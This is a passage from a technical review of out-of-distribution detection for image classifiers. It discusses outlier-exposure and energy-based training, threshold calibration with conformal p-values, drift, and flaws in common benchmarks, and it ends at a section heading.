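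The gains also depend on the OOD data. With ImageNet as ID data and a ResNet-50, ASH-S raised average AUROC on three far-OOD sets from 89.47% to 96.47%, which removes about two-thirds of the wrongly ordered ID-OOD pairs. On two near-OOD sets, it raised AUROC from 75.89% to 79.63%, which removes less than a sixth of them. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set that Yang and colleagues built to isolate new classes, the advantage of such methods disappears.

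### Training with auxiliary outliers

An edit can only use features that the network has already learned. Training with outliers can change the features themselves. **Outlier exposure**, a method from 2018, adds a second term to the usual loss. For training images x with labels y, outliers x′, K classes and a weight α, the loss is

mean over ID data of [−log p_y(x)] + α · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

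The first term raises the probability of the correct class. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and a uniform distribution. It is smallest when the network gives all K classes the same probability, so it pushes outliers towards the lowest possible MSP.

Equal class probabilities do not determine the energy score. The logits (6, 6, 6) and (0, 0, 0) both minimise the outlier term, but their energy scores are 7.10 and 1.10. If the network's logits always average zero, equal probabilities allow only one energy score. The outlier term then equals the energy score of x′, so training lowers that score directly.

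Liu and colleagues put the energy itself into the loss. With E for energy, the negative of the energy score, they add the following to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

mean over ID data of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

The first term lowers the energy of ID images only when it is above the margin m_in, and the second raises the energy of outliers only when it is below m_out. Because both terms depend on the absolute level of the logits, they also restrict the quantity c(x) that cross-entropy leaves free, at least on the training images.

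m_in must be lower than m_out to open a gap. Liu and colleagues' main text swaps the candidate values, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. Their appendix has the right order, with the best m_in at −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out at −5 for both. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses −25 for m_in and −7 for m_out.

The slip matters to anyone who copies the settings. For an image with energy −10, margins of −23 and −5 give a penalty of 13² = 169 if the image is ID and 5² = 25 if it is an outlier. With the two margins swapped, both penalties are zero, so the loss does not help separate such images. The default values in pytorch-ood can't be used to correct the slip, because *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy* sets both margins to −1.

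Liu and colleagues' loss uses separate margins for the ID and OOD energies, although a detector needs only the difference between them. They had also tried a single margin on that difference. The difference stayed stable, but the energies themselves did not settle, and training went more smoothly with separate margins. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers remained unconvinced that the loss needed two.

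Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, from which they removed everything that appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned a finished classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data), which took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The results, in per cent, were these:

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 test error |
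|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 24.04 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 24.30 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 24.58 |

Both methods used the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes, and neither changed classification accuracy much. The difference between the methods is less certain than the improvement both achieved, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once and chose the energy margins to minimise FPR95 on validation data.

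The improvement on CIFAR-100 was also uneven. Energy fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 85.82% to 28.97% on SVHN's house numbers, but only from 79.47% to 64.83% on the resized LSUN scenes. The Mahalanobis score reached 21.23% on those scenes without using any outliers.

### The choice of outliers and its costs

A network trained on outliers learns whatever features distinguish those particular images from the ID data, and these features may not distinguish other OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using natural images from TIN-597 as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their six OOD sets, but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from natural images.

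In the same experiment, Li and colleagues tested the two networks on known classes under covariate shift, using two other photograph collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these images by over 10%, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Their explanation is that the loss trains the network to be uncertain over a large range of inputs, which can include pictures of known classes in an unusual style.

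Liu and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy, but they measured it only on ordinary test images, without covariate shift. They also fine-tuned for only ten epochs, while Li and colleagues trained for 100. Li and colleagues tested only outlier exposure, so their figure may not hold for energy fine-tuning. A developer who expects fog or a new camera should measure accuracy under those conditions before adopting either loss.

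Another way to use outliers is to give them their own class. The classifier gets K + 1 outputs, and the probability of the last one serves as the OOD score. To test how well this generalises, Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". Among the remaining classes, the extra output detected only those similar to the training outliers, such as bottles and cans. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the porcupine. They used only two outlier classes, though, and a wider selection would probably cover more.

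Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, uses a wider selection of outliers. The ID data are photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a varied set chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. Before fine-tuning a ResNet-18, Shah set the energy margins at the median energies of the validation leaves and validation outliers. Shah then tested the network on cars, textures and flowers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five classes, and all figures are in per cent.

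| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 99.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 21.2 |
| Extra class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Trained without outliers, the network gave flowers higher scores than apple leaves more than half the time. Replacing MSP with energy did not help. Energy fine-tuning cut the share of accepted flowers to about a fifth and lowered accuracy by one point.

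The extra class clearly outperformed outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning when all three used the same 1,600 images as outliers. Shah still calls energy fine-tuning the best method and treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it has access to labelled outliers, although the other two methods had the same access.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' failure. The ID data here are close-ups of one kind of leaf, and almost any varied set of pictures helps a network learn to recognize what is not an apple leaf. Shah did not test the harder case, a leaf with a disease absent from training.

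Part of the gain may have causes other than training on outliers. Shah trained a network with five independent yes-or-no outputs instead of softmax, so that every class could receive a low probability at once. Without any outliers in training, its AUROC on flowers was 79.4%, close to the 82.6% of outlier exposure. The extra-class network used the same kind of outputs and was trained afresh from ImageNet weights, so its lead over the fine-tuned networks also reflects differences in training.

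In *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out of Distribution Detection*, Choi (2023) makes some outliers count more than others by varying the margin and weight of the outlier term in proportion to a quantity computed for each outlier. Choi reports better detection than with the fixed energy loss.

### Synthetic outliers

A developer without a suitable collection of outliers can make them from the ID images. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this by cutting out a patch, rotating the image, shuffling its parts, adding noise or blur, or reducing it to its edges. The method, OEST, then fine-tunes a classifier for ten epochs with the two-margin loss, using the altered images as outliers.

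A second version, OEST*, changes the loss. The paper objects that the normaliser Z, which a detector can ignore on a fixed network, changes as the network trains, so pushing down the energy of ID images need not raise their density. The new loss uses the difference between the energies of an altered image x⁺ and an ID image x, from which Z cancels:

−log σ((E(x⁺) − E(x)) / β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as the gap widens. The published formula omits the minus sign needed for minimisation.

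The new loss barely changed average AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 96.22% with the old loss to 96.30%. On CIFAR-100, it raised average AUROC from 83.32% to 88.03%, compared with 80.15% for plain energy. Most of the improvement over plain energy came from far-OOD data such as SVHN, where AUROC rose from 82.03% to 98.56%. On CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD for the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC fell from 79.05% to 75.22%, so the fine-tuning made the detector worse at recognising new classes of similar-looking photographs.

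A rotated or slightly blurred image of a dog still shows a dog, and the paper accepts that some transformed images keep their meaning. Training the network to give such images high energy teaches it to reject a covariate shift that, on the mainstream view, it should tolerate. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images stayed about the same (94.97% against 95.06%), but that does not measure the effect on blurred or rotated ones.

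*FodFoM* tries to make outliers that differ in content. Its first procedure runs as follows:

1. A captioning model describes each training image, and the class name is added to the caption.
2. A text encoder turns the caption t into a vector. For each class, Chen and colleagues select the vectors furthest from the class mean μ.
3. They move each selected vector a further step γ away from the mean: t′ = t + γ · (t − μ)/‖t − μ‖.
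4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces a picture from t′.

The second procedure locates the object in a training image and blurs it, leaving only the background. Classifiers often accept an OOD image because its background resembles that of a known class, and training on the blurred images teaches the network to rely on the object instead. The images from both procedures then form an extra class.

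The step size γ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the generator may produce an image that still belongs to the class, and training then teaches the network to reject it. A γ that is too large produces images that no longer resemble the ID data, which makes them less useful for teaching the network about near-OOD inputs.

Generating features instead of images takes less computation but requires assumptions about how features are distributed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, one such method, VOS, had an average FPR95 of 33.04%, worse than the plain energy score's 30.96%. Another, NPOS, did better than both, at 20.62%.

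### Unlabelled "wild" data

A deployed system accumulates unlabelled inputs. These usually include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so treating them all as outliers would train the detector to reject known classes. WOODS, a 2022 method that Shah includes in the comparison, avoids this with a constrained optimisation. It minimises the share of unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts, while rejecting at most a fraction α of labelled ID data and keeping the classification loss within a set limit.

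To see why this can work, let π be the fraction of wild inputs that are OOD. Then

share of wild inputs accepted = (1 − π) · TPR + π · FPR

The first limit holds the TPR at 1 − α or above. With π = 0.5 and a TPR of 95%, the share is 0.475 + 0.5 · FPR, and the optimiser can reduce it further only by rejecting more OOD inputs. This relies on the ID part of the wild data having the same distribution as the labelled ID data. If the wild photographs of known classes come from a different camera, the limit does not prevent the optimiser from rejecting them.

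Shah mixed about 1,500 unlabelled leaf images with the 1,600 outliers. WOODS reached an AUROC of 76.2% on flowers, compared with 41.5% for MSP, but scored below the methods trained on images labelled as outliers. It also had the lowest balanced accuracy of all the methods, at 91.6%. Shah also found training unstable, a problem largely absent from earlier papers on such methods.

SCONE (2023) extends WOODS to wild data that also contain known classes with a changed appearance. It adds an energy margin between ID and OOD inputs, and covariate-shifted inputs should lie inside that margin, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.scone*. A blurred leaf can then have higher energy than a clear one and still be accepted as a known class. This addresses the conflict that Li and colleagues found in outlier exposure between detecting outliers and tolerating new appearances, provided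 the wild data contain the kinds of change the system will later encounter.

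## Setting the threshold and predicting the alarms

Editing or fine-tuning a network changes how far apart the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie, but the detector still needs a threshold τ. Developers normally have only ID data to set it with, so they fix the share of ID inputs to reject. For a share of 5% the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside ID images that played no part in training the network or choosing its settings, and split them into a calibration set and a check set of, say, 1,000 images each.
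2. Compute the energy score of every calibration image and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The 5th percentile, here the 50th lowest score, becomes τ.
3. Apply τ to the check set. The detector should accept about 95% of it.

The training set cannot replace the calibration set. A network has been fitted to its training images, so they tend to score as more in-distribution than fresh images of the same classes. A threshold that rejects 5% of training images will therefore usually reject more than 5% of fresh ones. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, give this reason for reserving a separate calibration set in their detector of unknown ship transmitters.

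### Sampling error in the percentile

Another 1,000 calibration images would give a slightly different τ. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an exact result for the size of this error. Let n be the number of calibration images, α the intended rejection rate and ℓ the whole-number part of α(n + 1). If τ is the ℓ-th lowest score and ties do not occur, the true rejection rate for ID inputs follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whatever the network or score. For α = 5%, that gives these ranges:

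| Calibration images | Threshold τ | True rejection rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th lowest score | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest score | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest score | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the prediction on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, aimed for a 10% rejection rate with each, and measured the actual rate on more than 500,000 other images. The 53 rates scattered around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

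The check set also has sampling error. With 1,000 images in each set, a measured rejection rate between about 3% and 7% is compatible with a sound procedure. The check can reveal a large mistake, such as calibrating on training images, but it cannot confirm the rate to within one percentage point.

The relative error in the false alarm rate depends on nα, the number of calibration images expected below the threshold, so a stricter limit on false alarms needs more data to keep the same relative error. If reviewers can handle only 50 false alarms per 10,000 familiar inputs, α is 0.5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold τ is then the 5th lowest score, and the true rate could easily be from 0.2% to 1%.

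A developer who must not exceed the false-alarm limit α can choose a more cautious threshold. The 2025 paper *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* shows how to find one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 calibration images, α = 5% and δ = 10%, τ moves from the 50th to the 41st lowest score. The average false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%, but more OOD inputs get through.

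### How many alarms are right

Even if the detector rejects exactly 5% of ID inputs, most of its alarms can be false. For example, a system might receive 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and have an FPR95 of 33%, the average Liu and colleagues measured for energy on CIFAR-10. The detector then rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs and 67 of the 100 OOD inputs. Of these 562 alarms, 67 (12%) are correct. The next table repeats the calculation with the CIFAR-100 average of 73.6% and with ten times as many OOD inputs.

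| OOD share | FPR95 | False alarms | True alarms | OOD inputs missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 495 | 67 | 33 | 12% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 495 | 26 | 74 | 5% |
| 10% | 33% | 450 | 670 | 330 | 60% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 450 | 264 | 736 | 37% |

A better score has a limited benefit. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. To raise that percentage, the developer has to reject fewer familiar inputs.

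Abdul Razak and colleagues measured the trade-off in setting a stricter threshold. Ships identify themselves by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which does not check the claimed identity. The detector looks for traces of the transmitter's hardware in each burst of signal and raises an alarm if they match no enrolled ship. Its score is the distance from the burst's penultimate features to the nearest training features, rather than energy, accumulated over 50 bursts. The first two columns below give their results. The last two apply those results to 10,000 trials of 50 bursts each, with 1% of the trials from unknown ships.

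| False-alarm rate | Unknown ships caught | Alarms that are right | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.7% | 39% | – |
| 2% | 74.0% | 27% | 10 |
| 5% | 85.3% | 15% | 26 |

These are best-case figures, because the thresholds came from the test trials themselves, and the 1% row rests on only about five false alarms.

### Weighing the two errors

Whether 26 extra false alarms are worth one extra catch depends on what each error costs. Let π be the share of OOD inputs, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of accepting an OOD input. The average cost per input is

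(1 − π) · c_F · (1 − TPR) + π · c_M · FPR

The best threshold minimises this sum. In the first example, with π = 1% and FPR95 = 33%, the detector prevents 67 misses but raises 495 false alarms, so it is better than no detector only if a miss does more than 7.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. At an FPR95 of 73.6%, the ratio must exceed 18.8. Preventing one missed case of a rare skin disease may well justify 19 needless referrals to a clinician, but preventing one mislabelled holiday photograph would not justify 19 false alarms.

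Some common selection rules imply a cost ratio without stating one. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tries 99 thresholds and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy on validation data. Applied to OOD detection, that rule gives equal weight to the two error rates, which is the same as setting c_M/c_F to (1 − π)/π. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. According to the paper, the right threshold in practice may depend on the relative costs.

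Other recent work limits one type of error instead of weighing both types against each other. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), which concerns attacks on industrial networks, sets a separate threshold for one operating context. It picks the candidate with the fewest false alarms on validation data, as long as the share of attacks detected falls by no more than a fixed tolerance. For monitoring a data stream, *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) offers a choice between weighing delay against false alarms and fixing the average time between false alarms.

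The cost formula and the tolerance rule both require examples of what the detector should catch. For failure detection, labelled ID data provide some of these examples. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, chooses the threshold that best separates correct from wrong predictions on validation data. That threshold may not work for new classes, because their scores may differ from those of ordinary mistakes.

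New-class detection needs real OOD examples, and an FPR measured on a benchmark may not hold elsewhere. *SABRE* (2026) argues that even the ranking of detectors may not carry over to a new domain, and uses a small labelled sample from the deployment domain to choose among them. The same kind of sample could also give a rough estimate of FPR. If the detector accepts a third of 50 OOD inputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 46%. When 1% of inputs are OOD, finding 50 means labelling about 5,000.

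### Conformal p-values

Where no OOD examples exist, a developer can still obtain a guarantee about false alarms. Conformal outlier testing converts the energy score s(x) of a new input into a p-value by comparing it with the n calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 29 of 1,000 calibration images score no higher than the new input, p is 30/1,001, or about 0.03. The detector rejects the input if p ≤ α. At α = 5%, it rejects any input that scores below the 50th-lowest calibration score.

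Bates and colleagues state the guarantee that an ID input receives p ≤ α with probability at most α. It requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score of a new ID input is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list, so it lands among the lowest 50 with probability 50/1,001. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, even if the energy score does not track density.

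For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A score that was just a random number unrelated to the image would satisfy it, and at α = 5% the detector would accept 95% of OOD inputs. A score that ranked every OOD input as more in-distribution than every ID input would also satisfy it, and the detector would catch no OOD inputs. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, how well the method flags outliers depends on the score.

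The probability α is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values that are valid for the developer's own calibration set with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 10%, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The adjusted p-values are valid at every α simultaneously, so the developer can change α later without recalculating them. (Like Zhang and colleagues, Bates and colleagues count rejected ID inputs as false positives.)

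Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, even when π is unknown. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, keeps that share at or below a chosen level q on average. For a batch of m inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

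When OOD inputs are rare, this protection can prevent the detector from flagging any of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and q = 10%. Flagging 100 inputs requires each to have a p-value of at most 0.001. With a calibration set of 1,000 images, each flagged input must therefore score below every calibration image. About ten familiar inputs will do so by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would also have to. An energy detector with an FPR95 of 33% cannot achieve this, so the procedure would usually flag nothing.

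### Thresholds for each class

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". It can fail even under **label shift**, where the class frequencies change but each known class keeps its appearance. A single threshold rejects some classes more often than others, so the overall false-alarm rate depends on how common each class is.

Guarrera and colleagues set a single energy threshold for 95% acceptance and measured how acceptance differed between predicted classes. It ranged from 91.2% to 97.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 69.7% to 100% on an ImageNet network. If most inputs fell into the worst ImageNet class, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% towards 30%. An attacker could send many such inputs to overwhelm the reviewers.

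Their remedy is a separate threshold τⱼ for each class j, set at the 5th percentile of the scores of calibration inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The detector then compares each new input's score with the threshold of its predicted class. With energy scores, this change raised the average share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted from 38% to 41% on the CIFAR-10 network and from 58% to 66% on the ImageNet network, but lowered it from 73% to 71% on a CIFAR-100 network.

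Guarrera and colleagues report acceptance rates between 94.9% and 95.0% for every CIFAR-10 class when each class has its own threshold. With roughly 1,000 test images per class, the rates on fresh images would vary by about a percentage point from class to class. Such uniform rates suggest that the researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the benefit on new data is probably smaller than reported.

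Class-wise thresholds are worth considering when class frequencies change and every class has plenty of calibration data. With 50 images in a class, τⱼ is the 2nd lowest score, and the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 11%. With fewer than 19 images, the smallest possible p-value exceeds 0.05, so no threshold can guarantee a 5% limit. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge the problem of rare classes but leave it open. One option is to use a shared threshold for all the rare classes, though rejection rates will then be uneven within that group.

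### Drift and recalibration

Separate thresholds do not help if images of the known classes start to look different. Even a harmless change, such as a zoom, can lower their energy scores, so the detector rejects more of them. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, points to conformal methods for covariate shift. These typically reweight the calibration data to match the new inputs, which requires an estimate of how the two distributions differ.

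Abdul Razak and colleagues trained five networks on signals from 35 ships and set thresholds for 5% false alarms. At least ten days later, the same thresholds produced 20.9% false alarms. This rise barely showed in AUROC, which fell only from 0.967 to 0.956 with the networks held fixed, because the scores had shifted as a whole but known and unknown ships still ranked in nearly the same order.

Recalibration largely solved the problem. Abdul Razak and colleagues reset the thresholds using the first quarter of the known ships' new traffic, which took under five hours to collect. On the remaining traffic, false alarms averaged 5.3%, ranging from 3.0% to 9.2% across the five networks, and the detector caught 88.8% of unknown ships. When they used only the first tenth of the traffic, the thresholds were stricter, with 2.2% false alarms and 71.4% of unknown ships caught.

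Conformal p-values can reveal such drift. If new ID inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of −log p is close to 1. In the ship data, the average was 1.00 for test signals sampled at random from the original recording, 1.48 for signals recorded at least half an hour after the training data, and 1.61 after ten days. Most of the drift was therefore visible within the first recording session, but the random split hid it because 91% of its test signals came within a minute of a training signal from the same ship. Developers whose data arrive over time should take the calibration and check sets from later periods than the training data.

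Recalibration needs recent inputs that are known to be ID. If a developer uses all recent traffic instead, OOD inputs can lower the threshold. Suppose 10% of the traffic is OOD and the energy score separates it perfectly from the rest. The lowest 5% of scores then all belong to OOD inputs, and a threshold at the 5th percentile accepts the other half of them. With 1% OOD traffic the effect is slight, since the new threshold still rejects about 4% of ID inputs instead of the intended 5%. Abdul Razak and colleagues select recalibration signals by claimed identity, which leaves their method open to deliberate interference, because an impostor transmitting during recalibration would raise the alarm threshold.

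Even with clean data, recalibration restores only the acceptance rate for familiar inputs. If the energy scores of familiar inputs have fallen towards those of unfamiliar ones, τ must be lowered too, and the detector accepts more inputs from new classes than it did before the drift.

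## Choosing test data and metrics

The alarm counts in the previous section used an FPR95 of 33% or 73.6%. Both are averages over six image collections that Liu and colleagues chose in 2020. The same energy score can look far better or far worse with other test images or a different rule about what to reject.

### The usual protocol

A typical evaluation has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on an ID dataset and keep it fixed.
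2. Compute the score for the ID test images and for images from several OOD datasets.
3. Calculate AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset, using the same ID test images each time.
4. Average the results over the OOD datasets.

Liu and colleagues, like many others, followed it with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, but the OOD datasets varied. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained that the lack of a common benchmark led to unfair comparisons and inconclusive results. When Zhang and colleagues prepared version 1.5, they compared the test sets of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern.

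OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the data as follows. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that needs less computation.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD data for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
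| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | a separate part of OpenImage-O |

A method with adjustable settings uses those that give the best AUROC on the tuning data. On the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times. For ImageNet-1K, they applied the post-hoc scores to a single public ResNet-50. The AUROC results for MSP and energy were these, in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

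| ID data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy has the higher average on all four far-OOD groups but on only one near-OOD group. On CIFAR-10, both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of energy's results, so a paper with a single training run could have reported either score as better.

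Other methods change rank between benchmarks. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features has the best near-OOD AUROC of all post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 (90.64%), but on ImageNet-1K it falls to 71.10%, below plain MSP. OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), therefore has six separate rankings. Its latest news item dates from June 2023, so recent methods may be missing.

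### Known classes in the OOD data

An OOD test set should contain no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked this for ImageNet-1K by looking through 400 random images from each common test set. They excluded unclear images from the count.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class | Role in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | – |
| Species | 57.0% | – |
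| SSB-easy | 53.4% | – |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | near-OOD |
| COOD | 38.2% | – |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | – |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | – |
| Textures | 25.6% | far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | – |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | far-OOD |

Some of the contamination comes from overlapping class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in the images, such as a zebra among the images of striped textures or a plate next to a table knife.

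Contamination limits the results that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a detector rejects every image without a known class and scores every image with one like an ordinary ID image. On SSB-hard, where 41.6% of the images are contaminated, it would accept 95% of those, for an FPR95 of 39.5%. Its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or 79.2%. These limits are approximate, because a known object in the background may get a lower score than one in the foreground. OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard also has 980 classes, while the audited copy had 1,000, but removing 20 classes could reduce the contamination only to about 40%.

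This contamination can penalise better networks more. In a photograph of a flying fox in front of some oranges, a vision transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted that as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

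Whether the oranges make the photograph in-distribution depends on the application. The label "orange" is useful to a system that tags everything in a picture, but not to one that has to identify the animal. Bitterwolf and colleagues follow the common assumption that an OOD image contains no known class, even in the background.

The NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) test set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its creators inspected each image and removed every doubtful case. Energy had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on 11 of 26 networks. The networks' training largely explains the split. Energy did better on eight of the nine networks that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes, but on only one of the twelve trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

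NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a camera fault could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues use each set as a unit test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some detectors that did well on photographs did badly on these tests. On a ConvNeXt network without the larger pretraining, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none.

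### Clues from the image source

A test set with no known classes can still be too easy if its images differ from the training images in resolution, file processing or style. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because resizing left obvious artefacts. Liu and colleagues used the resized LSUN scenes as one of the six OOD sets in their 2020 tests.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and built a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in its first layer. These statistics describe contrast and texture and contain little information about which object is in the image, yet the score reached an AUROC above 99.7% on each of six OOD sets. A high AUROC on such sets is therefore not evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

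Test images from the same source as the ID data reduce the problem. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, so OpenOOD uses each as near-OOD data for the other. ImageNet-OOD applies the same idea to ImageNet-1K.

Selecting difficult images can introduce another bias. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 classified with high softmax confidence, so MSP on a similar network will do badly on them. Another score can then look better than MSP without being better on ordinary unfamiliar images.

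### Too few new classes, and tuning on them

A test set with thousands of images may cover few classes. NINCO has 64, and the Places subset for ImageNet has 50. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* 

(2025) puts ImageNet-OOD at 637. A detector tends to succeed or fail on images of the same class together, so the precision of an average depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images. With energy on a pretrained vision transformer, FPR95 averaged 36.9% over NINCO's classes, with a standard deviation of about 31 points between them. The margin of error would be about 8 points either way if the 64 classes were a random sample of everything unfamiliar, but they are not, since 35 of them come from the Species collection.

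Tuning a method on the same OOD data used to test it also inflates its results. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN and the Mahalanobis score among the methods tuned this way. OpenOOD uses separate images for tuning and testing, but takes both from the same collections, Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O. A method with many settings can still adapt to the look of those collections, an advantage that a developer without OOD examples won't have. The energy score doesn't benefit because it needs no tuning.

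Training outliers need the same care. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of their classes also appeared in the test sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 removes the shared classes, but some training outliers still resemble test images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 80.91% for energy on an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD data, the lead was less than two points.

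### Full-spectrum testing

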